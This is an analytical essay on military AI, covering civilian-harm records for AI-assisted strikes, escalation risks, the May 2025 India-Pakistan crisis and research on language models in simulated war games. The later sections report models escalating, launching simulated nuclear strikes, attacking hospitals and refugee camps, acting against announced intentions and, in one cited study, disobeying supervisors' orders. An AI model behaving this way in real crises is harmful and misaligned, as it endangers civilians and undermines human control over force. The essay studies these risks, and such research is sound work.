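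A useful record of each strike would first state what the software did, because finding a target, ranking it and matching a weapon to it can each cause a different error. It would also include the target's score and the threshold applied, the age of the evidence, any alerts that staff dismissed, how long the reviewer took and how many civilians died. Records of rejected targets are just as important, because without them nobody can count the strikes that software helped to prevent, and that count is the strongest evidence its supporters could offer.

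Researchers could then compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules. The best time to do this is when an armed force gives a system to some units before others, particularly if it chooses the order at random. Otherwise commanders might use AI mainly for the hardest cases, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

Testing whether AI reduces civilian harm would require comparing many strikes made with and without it. If 20 per cent of ordinary strikes harm civilians and AI cuts this to 15 per cent, researchers would need about 900 strikes of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If AI halved the rate to 10 per cent, they would need about 200 of each. The Airwars study of Somalia covered 217 strikes in total. The Iran campaign hit more than enough targets, but only the armed forces know which software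 they used for each one.

The Pentagon already has many of the records needed to establish a baseline for how often people misidentify civilians without recognition software. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in the Middle East since 2014. In one, from 2015, a "heavy object" that a man was dragging turned out to be a child.

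Congress also requires a Pentagon report on civilian harm. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes the latest report, which covers attacks in Yemen in 2025. Congress could require the report to name the software used in each strike, disclosed after a year or two to protect current operations.

*US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm from its strikes in Somalia. The command still announces strikes, so outsiders can track how often it attacks, but they have to rely on witnesses and local reporters to learn whom it killed.

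## How a small war could spread

The American air campaign in Somalia has gone on for years without starting a wider war. A clash between two well-armed neighbours, however, could spread within days, and many analysts fear that AI would make it spread faster. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer Says, "War"*, describe two ways a government could use AI in decisions to use force. AI could run automated defences that act without waiting for an order, or it could advise the people who give the orders. These uses could lead to escalation in four ways. Leaders may have less time to decide, an opponent may mistake an automated act for a deliberate one, automated systems may react to each other, and forecasts may make leaders too confident that they can control the fighting.

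### Warnings that arrive before anyone understands them

In May 2024, shortly after Taiwan's President Lai Ching-te took office, China held a military exercise called Joint Sword-2024A around the island. Governments in the region could see the ships and aircraft, but they couldn't be sure whether Beijing was sending a political message, putting pressure on Taiwan or preparing to fight. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses the exercise to show how a warning can arrive before anyone understands it. The commentary stresses that this "was not an AI crisis". But software can now flag unusual ship movements in seconds, while officials still need time to weigh the explanations and consult allies.

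The delay matters because leaders need less certainty to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion. A government that sees a 20 per cent chance of attack may sensibly send two destroyers to sea. The other side's software then detects the destroyers, and its officials have to interpret a movement that their own exercise provoked. RSIS suggests asking whether a response is visible, whether leaders can reverse it, and whether it commits them or narrows their later choices. Recalling staff to a headquarters does better on those tests than sending the destroyers.

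Faster software can also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and staff need six to confirm the launch, leaving four to decide. Software that confirms it in one minute leaves nine. Leaders lose that gain only if the attacker speeds up too, for example by cutting the warning from ten minutes to five. Davis (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* that AI analysis will benefit stability to the extent that better information leads to informed decisions. Such analysis could calm a crisis by showing that the other side's tanks are still in their sheds.

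Leaders can also wait. Foreign Policy In Focus' *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* argues that hesitation has often restrained leaders in past crises. How dangerous waiting is depends on what the enemy could destroy in the meantime. A government whose warships are all in one harbour has more reason to hurry than one whose ships are already at sea. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommends that NATO delegate authority in advance for situations with very little time. That would prevent paralysis, but political leaders would lose the choice to wait. The time-pressure argument is therefore strongest for exposed forces whose local commanders already have permission to fire.

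### Two patrol fleets and a wrongful shot

Suppose two countries patrol a disputed stretch of sea with armed, uncrewed boats. The boats meet 3,000 times a year, or about eight times a day, and each encounter carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that a software error makes one of them fire. The chance of a year without a wrongful shot is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 95 per cent.

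If both fleets add a check that stops nine in ten of these shots, the chance of at least one in a year drops to 26 per cent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is 95 per cent.

If only one fleet adds the check and each fleet causes half the errors, the yearly figure is 81 per cent. The gain is modest, but it doesn't require the rival's consent. According to Breaking Defense, experts in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution similarly concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused or broke them.

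The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when every boat in a fleet runs the same program. If a faulty update made boats fire by mistake in groups of three, the average could stay at three shots a year while the chance of any shots in a year fell to 63 per cent. But three boats firing on the same morning would look much more like an attack than one boat firing alone.

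Whether a wrongful shot leads to war depends on whether anyone died, whether the victim's boats return fire automatically, and whether its leaders believe someone ordered the shot. Kunertova argues that damage and casualties drive escalation, regardless of whether the weapon used AI. At a workshop for that study, experts ranked possible responses to an AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region and placed diplomacy and electronic warfare above strikes. The wargames about lost drones suggest that a hole in an empty boat would probably bring a mild response too.

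The third condition, belief, can be met by mistake, and a good safety check can make an accidental shot more likely to be misread as deliberate. Suppose the victim's government thinks its rival would order an attack in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. Without the check, accidents happen in 10 of every 10,000, so a shot has only a 9 per cent chance of being deliberate. With the check, accidents fall to 1 in 10,000 and the chance rises to 50 per cent.

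The check is still worth having. If 2 per cent of accidental shots led to war, three shots a year would mean a 6 per cent annual risk of war. If the check cut the shots to 0.3 a year, but the added suspicion meant that 10 per cent of them led to war, the risk would be 3 per cent, so cutting shots by nine-tenths would halve the risk of war.

The best objection to this route is that automation can help both governments avoid escalating, because one can blame a malfunction and the other can accept that explanation without looking weak. But a government that attacked deliberately can also blame a malfunction. The explanation is more believable if the government gives something up, for instance by recalling its boats and paying compensation.

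### Automated systems reacting to each other

If two opposing fleets return fire automatically, one error can start an exchange that nobody ordered. Analysts call the extreme case a "flash war", and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the dangers that critics attribute to military AI. The name comes from the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share indices had already fallen that day when a large automated sell order hit a volatile market. Trading programs sold to one another, many buyers withdrew, and the indices fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes before rebounding almost as quickly.

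Each program was following a rule that made sense on its own, and military rules can combine in the same way. If each side answers an attack with 1.2 times the force it suffered, the tenth reply is about six times as strong as the original attack. If each answers with 0.8 times the force, the tenth reply is about a tenth as strong. Ten replies might take ten nights between governments but only minutes between machines, which would leave people far less time to step in.

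The comparison with the 2010 flash crash understates some risks of automated fighting and overstates others. In 2010 a five-second automatic pause in the main futures market helped to stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Two hostile navies have no equivalent of an exchange to pause the fighting, and a sinking cannot be undone. But trading programs could sell almost instantly and had permission to do so, whereas boats need time to come within range, they run out of ammunition, and most military software cannot order a strike. Runaway escalation is therefore most plausible between air defences and drones, or in cyber operations, where machines already act in seconds. The strongest objection to the flash-war argument is that a government can keep people in control of any response beyond self-defence.

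In the wargame most often cited on this danger, from RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much freedom to give them. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve, presumably because a threat is more credible when nobody has to decide to carry it out. But a rival can't see a software setting, so the signal may fail while the danger remains. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals to de-escalate. They call the work exploratory, and a single game can't show how often such escalation would happen or whether human crews would have done better.

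### Confidence that a fight will stay limited

Simulations are much better at predicting what a missile will hit than how the enemy's government will react. CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, argues that software can blur this difference by presenting both as probabilities, which makes war seem more calculable than it is. The errors also accumulate. If a program predicts each enemy reply correctly 80 per cent of the time, it has a 41 per cent chance of predicting four in a row.

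Better forecasts could also restrain leaders. A minister who sees the 41 per cent forecast may drop the plan, and a reliable estimate of the enemy's strength can correct the overconfidence that, in bargaining models, leads to war. Even without computers, leaders have overestimated their control of wars, so the argument needs evidence that new technology adds to their confidence.

Some evidence comes from crisis games run by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution. According to Hoover's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative*, her main series was designed as an experiment, originally to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability. In 2023, Schneider and two colleagues reported the results for 580 players. Some groups had a secret cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable.

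Fear of that vulnerability gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger was that players with the cyber weapon trusted it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. To a lesser extent, vulnerable groups also tended to delegate or automate the decision to launch. The games tested cyber weapons, so they support the false-confidence argument about AI only by analogy, and the players knew that nobody would die.

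### Newer games with human players

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts play through a two-move crisis between the United States and China, mainly to compare their choices with those of language models. Players' choices in the first move had no effect on the second, which kept the comparison fair but meant the game could not show one reprisal leading to another.

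The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game that did allow this. A human team and a language model each played the US National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis, and the same human China team responded to each council separately. The two councils soon faced different Chinese moves, so differences between their choices don't necessarily reflect how people and machines decide. The China team also kept raising the pressure on both.

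In November 2025, the National Security Institute had NATO defence attachés play against an AI-run Russia in an Arctic crisis. The game was meant to find out whether an off-the-shelf model could play a believable opponent, according to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). It didn't test how the attachés made decisions, so it provides little evidence about whether AI would make a real crisis worse.

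None of these games compares the same crisis with and without AI-assisted warning, which would be the most direct test of the time-pressure argument. A researcher could give half the teams an alert two hours earlier, without explaining what it meant, and count how many teams in each group moved forces in view of the enemy.

### Why nuclear weapons can make small fights seem safe

Two countries that can destroy each other have a strong reason to avoid all-out war. If both are confident that the other will stop short of it, each may feel freer to shell a border post or bomb a camp. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, uses a framework in which Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald treat the paradox as one of four kinds of nuclear crisis.

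| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders have little control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little reason to use nuclear weapons first | Stability-instability: limited fights under a nuclear ceiling | Brinkmanship: each side hopes the other will back down before something goes wrong |
| Strong reason to use them first | Staircase: deliberate steps, any of which could lead to nuclear use | Firestorm: fear and speed push both sides to strike first |

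The paradox has a limit, because nuclear weapons restrain people from starting or enlarging a small fight only if that fight could turn nuclear. A 1 in 200 risk of nuclear war may look acceptable in a single crisis, but over 20 such crises it adds up to about a 10 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war.

AI could affect the paradox in two ways. Precise, crewless weapons make limited strikes look safer, which encourages more strikes. Faster and less predictable systems could also reduce leaders' control and move a crisis from the left column of the table to the right. These effects are most dangerous together, when a government thinks the crisis is still in the left column after it has moved to the right. Wan (2026) similarly warns in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* that states can become complacent and more aggressive when they assume they are skilled at controlling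 escalation.

### Four days in May 2025

The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan is the best recent test of how a small war could spread. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure, and Pakistan probably shot down several Indian jets. Both sides then launched drone attacks. On the last night India hit at least eleven sites, including air bases, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) puts the total dead at under 200.

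India has described its use of AI fairly openly. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems at the time, told reporters that 23 software applications had together provided a picture of the battlefield. One model combined 26 years of data with live feeds to predict where a gun or missile unit would be along the border. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* quotes his claim of 94 per cent accuracy, while Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) quotes him as saying "over 90 per cent". Neither article defines accuracy, so readers can't tell how many units the model missed. Other software forecast the weather for long-range artillery. Sahni said people stayed involved in the decisions.

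South Asian Voices (2026) describes AI-targeted strikes on major cities, but Sahni's account supports the narrower claim that AI helped find Pakistani units near the border and aim artillery. India also reportedly used Israeli Harpy drones against air-defence radars. A Harpy searches for radar signals and dives on the source without an operator, so it counts as an autonomous weapon, although its design long predates modern machine learning.

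Much less is known about Pakistan. It made no comparable public claims about AI, according to an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post (2026) that strongly favours India. Asia Times reports that the Pakistani air force has set up an AI centre, and APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* describes an AI-enabled exercise that the air force completed in February 2026. Neither source shows what Pakistan used in the fighting nine months earlier.

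The timing suggests that AI did not rush either government. India waited 15 days before its first strike, and the main attacks then came roughly once a night. That left time for the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, to telephone India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, before the heaviest night. Asia Times argues that AI shortened the time between detection and action and so left less room for political judgement. That may be true of an artillery battery, but there is no public evidence that it was true of either cabinet. Asia Times also credits Pakistani officials' choices with helping to contain the fighting.

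Misreading did occur, though the clearest case had a cause older than military AI. On the night of 7 May Pakistan apparently sent drones towards more than a dozen places in India, then denied it. India attacked Pakistani air defences the next morning and called this a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistanis who believed the denial saw a new attack rather than a response. According to the Stimson Center, even those who didn't believe it may have thought that strikes on Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities, were out of proportion to drones over smaller Indian cities. Each side could therefore think it was only matching the other while the fighting grew.

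Cheap drones probably helped make those exchanges possible. In StratNews Global's *India-Pakistan Drone Skirmishes Signal New Era In Regional Military Rivalry*, the scholar Walter Ladwig notes that countries could send drones to places where they might not have risked crewed aircraft. The drones may also have limited the harm, because the two sides might otherwise have used jets. There is no public evidence that automated systems set each other off. Indian air defences fired at waves of drones over several nights, and commanders and politicians appear to have made the decisions to hit back.

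McClafferty interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers, and concluded that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Both sides thought they could fight a limited conventional battle without triggering nuclear war, an example of the stability-instability paradox. Their confidence is also the strongest evidence for the false-confidence route, but it seems to have come from past crises and nuclear doctrine, and nobody has shown that an AI forecast contributed to it.

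The outcome may add to that confidence. One lesson in Carnegie Endowment (2025) is that clearly defined objectives leave room for punitive strikes. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* advises caution about both sides' claims that they had carefully managed the risk of a wider war. The Stimson Center also found that each government's actions sometimes surprised the other.

AI's most visible effect on the crisis was fake news. Wan reports that mainstream outlets in both countries broadcast AI-generated material about captured territory and successful strikes. General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer, said the armed forces had spent 15 per cent of their time countering false stories. One deepfake showed Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, conceding defeat. SIPRI, quoted in ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*, warned that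 disinformation combined with strikes on nuclear-related military sites "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis".

The most dangerous rumour was that India had bombed a Pakistani nuclear store in the Kirana Hills. India denied it, and the Stimson Center found minimal evidence for it. One of the circulating videos came from another conflict. Pakistan's commanders could check the site themselves, which is the main reason to doubt that such a fake would lead them to launch. A fake about the other side's territory is harder to check. If a convincing video had shown Pakistani crews loading warheads, Indian officials would have needed satellite images or a phone call to disprove it, while their public demanded a response.

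## How language models behave in simulated crises

An official with minutes to judge a video of enemy crews loading warheads might ask a language model what the video shows and how to respond. Researchers test what models might recommend by having them play or advise a government in an invented crisis. Models have often escalated in these tests and have sometimes used nuclear weapons, but how often they do so depends heavily on the test's setup.

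### Eight countries, 27 actions and a score

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that several later studies adapted. Copies of one model played eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, starting from an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation with no initial event. Each copy received instructions to make military and foreign-policy decisions for its country, along with a description of every country's aims and history. Each day it wrote out its private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. It could also send messages to other countries. Another model then summarised the consequences, and the next day began from that summary.

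Every action has a score, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. Models answer with some randomness, so the researchers ran each simulation ten times. The averages can mislead, because an average of 6 could come from moderate escalation in all ten runs or from one nuclear strike and nine runs with no escalation.

All five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base) escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated the most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

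Lamparth and colleagues compared the models with human players, which Rivera's team had not done, by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same US–China crisis as 48 teams of experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The teams that the models simulated hardly ever argued. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what a team did, which suggests that models may be poor at imitating a particular enemy leader.

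These two studies are now history, because developers have long since replaced all the models in them.

### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

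On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but did not show the values to the models. Limited nuclear use, a strike on a military target, had a value of 450.

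In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose an action worth 450 or more. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but two of the actions above 450 are threats to destroy cities, so a few of these games may have included a threat but no strike. Threats worked badly, as the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a move at the nuclear level.

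The models made no concessions in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 actions they could choose were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest thing they did was return their forces to where they had started, which happened 45 times.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in another, and this rule turned both into all-out war.

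GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In six games without one, it reached 450 once and lost all four of its games against other models. In eight games with a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won six. Payne concludes that a model which looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another.

But the scenarios differed in more than the deadline. One deadline scenario included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another included an instruction to consider all options because defeat would destroy the regime. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He also expected newer models to soon replace the three he tested, and they have.

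### Hospitals and refugee camps on the list

A model can also do serious harm without widening a war, by choosing unlawful targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted the earlier game to test this. Six countries fought a 14-turn air conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Of the 30 available actions, 15 were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets (those serving both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations) and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

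GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all since superseded, played 30 games each. Llama attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per game, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, but only the gap between Llama's and Gemini's averages was statistically significant. The region made no significant difference to attacks on civilian targets.

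The share of games with an unlawful strike overstates how indiscriminate the models were, because each game involves 252 choices, with six countries each choosing three actions on each of 14 turns. Picking at random from the list would produce about 42 attacks on civilian targets per game, compared with Llama's three or four. The models clearly avoided these targets, but not reliably enough for software that proposes strikes. At Llama's rate, a headquarters considering 1,000 proposals a day would have to catch about 14 attacks on places like hospitals.

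The attacks also became more harmful as the games went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilians a strike on each type of civilian or dual-use target would kill, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Since the estimate for each type of target was fixed, the models must have shifted towards more harmful targets. Each estimate rests on only three past attacks, so the estimates are better for comparing models than for predicting deaths.

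### The same question, asked five times

In the largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of running a game. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which real country was seeking advice and added sentences to some versions to raise the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of three options: no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

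The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of responses for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The combined rate depended more on which country was asking for advice than on the added pressure. Across all models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because some states do rely more on early nuclear threats.

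The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single test can therefore miss a dangerous answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, one run will miss it 80 per cent of the time, and five runs will miss it about a third of the time.

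Consistency does not make a model safe, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer five times on 72 per cent of escalation prompts, far more than any other model. It had the highest rates of recommending both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent). Restraint in a crisis does not guarantee cooperation on other nuclear questions either. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven.

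Successors to the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in this test were available by December 2026, four months after the results came out.

### What fifty extra words can do

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that users can control much of this behaviour themselves. They repeated the eight-country game, from the neutral start only, with a small model, Mistral-7B. They expected it to be hard to restrain because its developer had given it little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words and, separately, lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

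| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The original instructions led to about six nuclear strikes in ten runs, and the request to de-escalate led to none. This large improvement took almost no effort, and it shows that earlier studies partly measured the effects of careless instructions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

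The request slowed escalation but didn't stop it. On the last day the average score was still 6.5, compared with 11.1 under the original instructions. The study covers one small model and ten runs per change, and it doesn't measure whether the countries achieved any of their other goals. That omission matters because restraint can mean losing. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and kept losing. An army whose model kept losing exercises might well delete the fifty-word request.

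Instructions can also backfire. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without the president's priorities, which included avoiding an escalating crisis with China. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when given the priorities, possibly because protecting American lives ranked above avoiding escalation. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which newer models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

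A change to the prompt that seems unrelated to safety can affect a model's advice as much as the de-escalation request. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent. An officer could easily add that instruction just to make the reasoning readable.

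Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five models answer in their own words. The answers to a crisis prompt varied far more than differences in phrasing could explain, and rewording the prompt or running it again could change the decision. The study used a temperature of 1, as did the benchmark. A lower temperature would probably remove some of the variation between runs, but it wouldn't remove the effect of rewording. It might also hide uncertainty from the officer, because a model that recommends a threat in six runs out of ten at a high temperature may recommend it nearly every time at a low one.

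So the remedy works only for the exact model and instructions tested. A headquarters that relies on it would have to use the tested wording, stop users from editing it, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

### From a game to a war

Treating these tests as evidence about real wars relies on four assumptions that are open to doubt: that a model would act in a war as it does in a game, that the escalation came from the model rather than the test, that people would do better, and that armed forces would give models the power to act.

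Researchers cannot easily tell whether a model treats a game as real. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions had real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. But the instructions also said that AI controlled the other countries, which were named after colours, so a model had reason to suspect a game. Several of the nine models Touchent tested refused to answer when he asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when he presented the question as an academic game. A model that launches a nuclear strike in a game might therefore refuse to do so in a real crisis. Conversely, because headquarters often run exercises, a model that has learned to play along with them might mistake a real war for an exercise.

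The lists of actions and the rules invite escalation in some tests. Drinkall admits that making half the actions strikes may have encouraged aggression. In Payne's games, the side that takes the more forceful action gains territory, and threats against cities count in full only after someone has used a nuclear weapon. The scenario texts include warnings that backing down will look weak. A model that tries to win under such rules will escalate, and so would a sensible human player. Three of the tests included GPT-5.2, so they can be compared.

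| Test | What nuclear force achieves | What GPT-5.2 did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Touchent | A launch always wins, without retaliation | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Payne | The more forceful side gains territory | Reached 450 or more in 9 of 14 games; never deliberately chose all-out war |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing, as there is no winner | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation responses |

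The tests also differ in other ways, such as their length and the kinds of strike on offer. Still, a model whose rate of nuclear use ranges from under 2 per cent to over 90 per cent has no single natural rate. Much of the escalation in these studies comes from their rules. This weakens any claim that language models are naturally warlike, but it isn't reassuring about their use in war, because real commanders also tell their staff to win.

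Even in a test without a winner, the list of choices can leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues repeated some prompts with "none of the above" added. Models chose it in 19 per cent of responses about escalation. Across all topics, in most cases where a model chose it, at least one expert judged that the model's own proposal was closest to the answer it had usually given before. The original list of choices had therefore distorted the results only moderately.

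There is little evidence that people would do better. The studies by Drinkall and Payne had no human players, and neither did the benchmark. The best comparison is still the US–China game, in which teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94 per cent of the time. Among teams that began by de-escalating, 65 per cent of the human ones turned aggressive, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. The human experts were somewhat more restrained than the models but still often aggressive, and their game had no nuclear options. Real leaders have avoided nuclear war for 80 years, but Payne suggests that luck may have helped, and we don't know how many of those leaders would have played his game peacefully.

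The weakest assumption is that armed forces will let a model decide. Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. Below the nuclear level, Drinkall lists American military programmes that use or may use language models, and describes none of them as giving a model the power to order an attack. The most ambitious, Thunderforge, drafts operation plans and tests courses of action in simulated wargames under human oversight.

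### When the model only advises

Most military language models summarise information or propose options. A slanted summary is much harder to spot than a bad decision by a model that acts on its own, or than a recommendation to bomb a refugee camp, which an officer would presumably reject. Suppose a model condenses 40 reports about a neighbour's army into one page. It mentions the 12 that describe tanks leaving their bases but omits the three that say the soldiers have leave booked for next week. Every sentence on the page is true, and the officer would have to read all 40 reports to notice the omission.

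In Payne's games, each model had to predict its opponent's next move, which gives some idea of how such slants differ between models. On average, GPT-5.2's opponents acted 43 points more forcefully than it predicted, while Gemini's acted 55 points less forcefully. Claude's errors almost cancelled out. The models faced different opponents, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an adviser like GPT-5.2 would tend to reassure a government and one like Gemini would tend to alarm it. Before one of GPT-5.2's final attacks, Gemini noted in its reasoning that its opponent's empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but it still predicted only another threat, so a minister who read only the forecast would have missed the warning.

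The benchmark's results by country raise a similar concern. A model that readily recommends nuclear threats when advising North Korea may also predict them when an American analyst asks what Pyongyang will do next. That prediction could reflect North Korean policy accurately, or it could exaggerate the danger and lead Washington to act too early. Nobody has yet tested whether the tendency carries over from recommendations to forecasts.

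A slant in how a model ranks options would take a long time to show up in practice. Suppose a neutral staff would put the most forceful option first in 50 per cent of crises, and a model would do so in 60 per cent. Each would have to handle about 390 crises to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No headquarters will ever see that many, so the armed forces would have to test for the slant before a crisis. Officers using the rankings would probably never notice it, and automation bias would make them less likely to look.

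## Nuclear deterrence and the survival of retaliatory forces

Second-strike forces are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. They deter attack because an enemy that destroys 95 of 100 missiles could still lose a city to each of the remaining five. They also allow more time for decisions. A government that expects its weapons to survive can spend an hour checking whether its software has ranked the options badly, while one that expects to lose them has much less time.

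States protect their retaliatory forces by hardening them, hiding them or building more than an attacker could destroy. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was undermining hardening and hiding. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that one American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. At the 2017 rate, aiming two warheads at each of 200 silos would leave about two silos intact, if the misses were independent.

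Better navigation and guidance made silos vulnerable, largely without AI. AI matters more for hidden forces, such as mobile missiles and submarines. The fear is that recognition software will find them and that weapons, perhaps conventional ones, will destroy them before they move. A government that expects this may send its forces out of their bases early in a crisis, or launch its missiles before it loses them.

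### Finding a truck in a large country

A mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries a missile and keeps changing position. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the search for these launchers as a test case that the United States, China and Russia use for adding AI to their kill chains.

Target-recognition software needs images before it can find retaliatory forces. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) calculates that camera satellites can see the ground only about 30 per cent of the time, because of darkness and cloud. In a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases, all four were visible at once for 64 of 8,760 hours.

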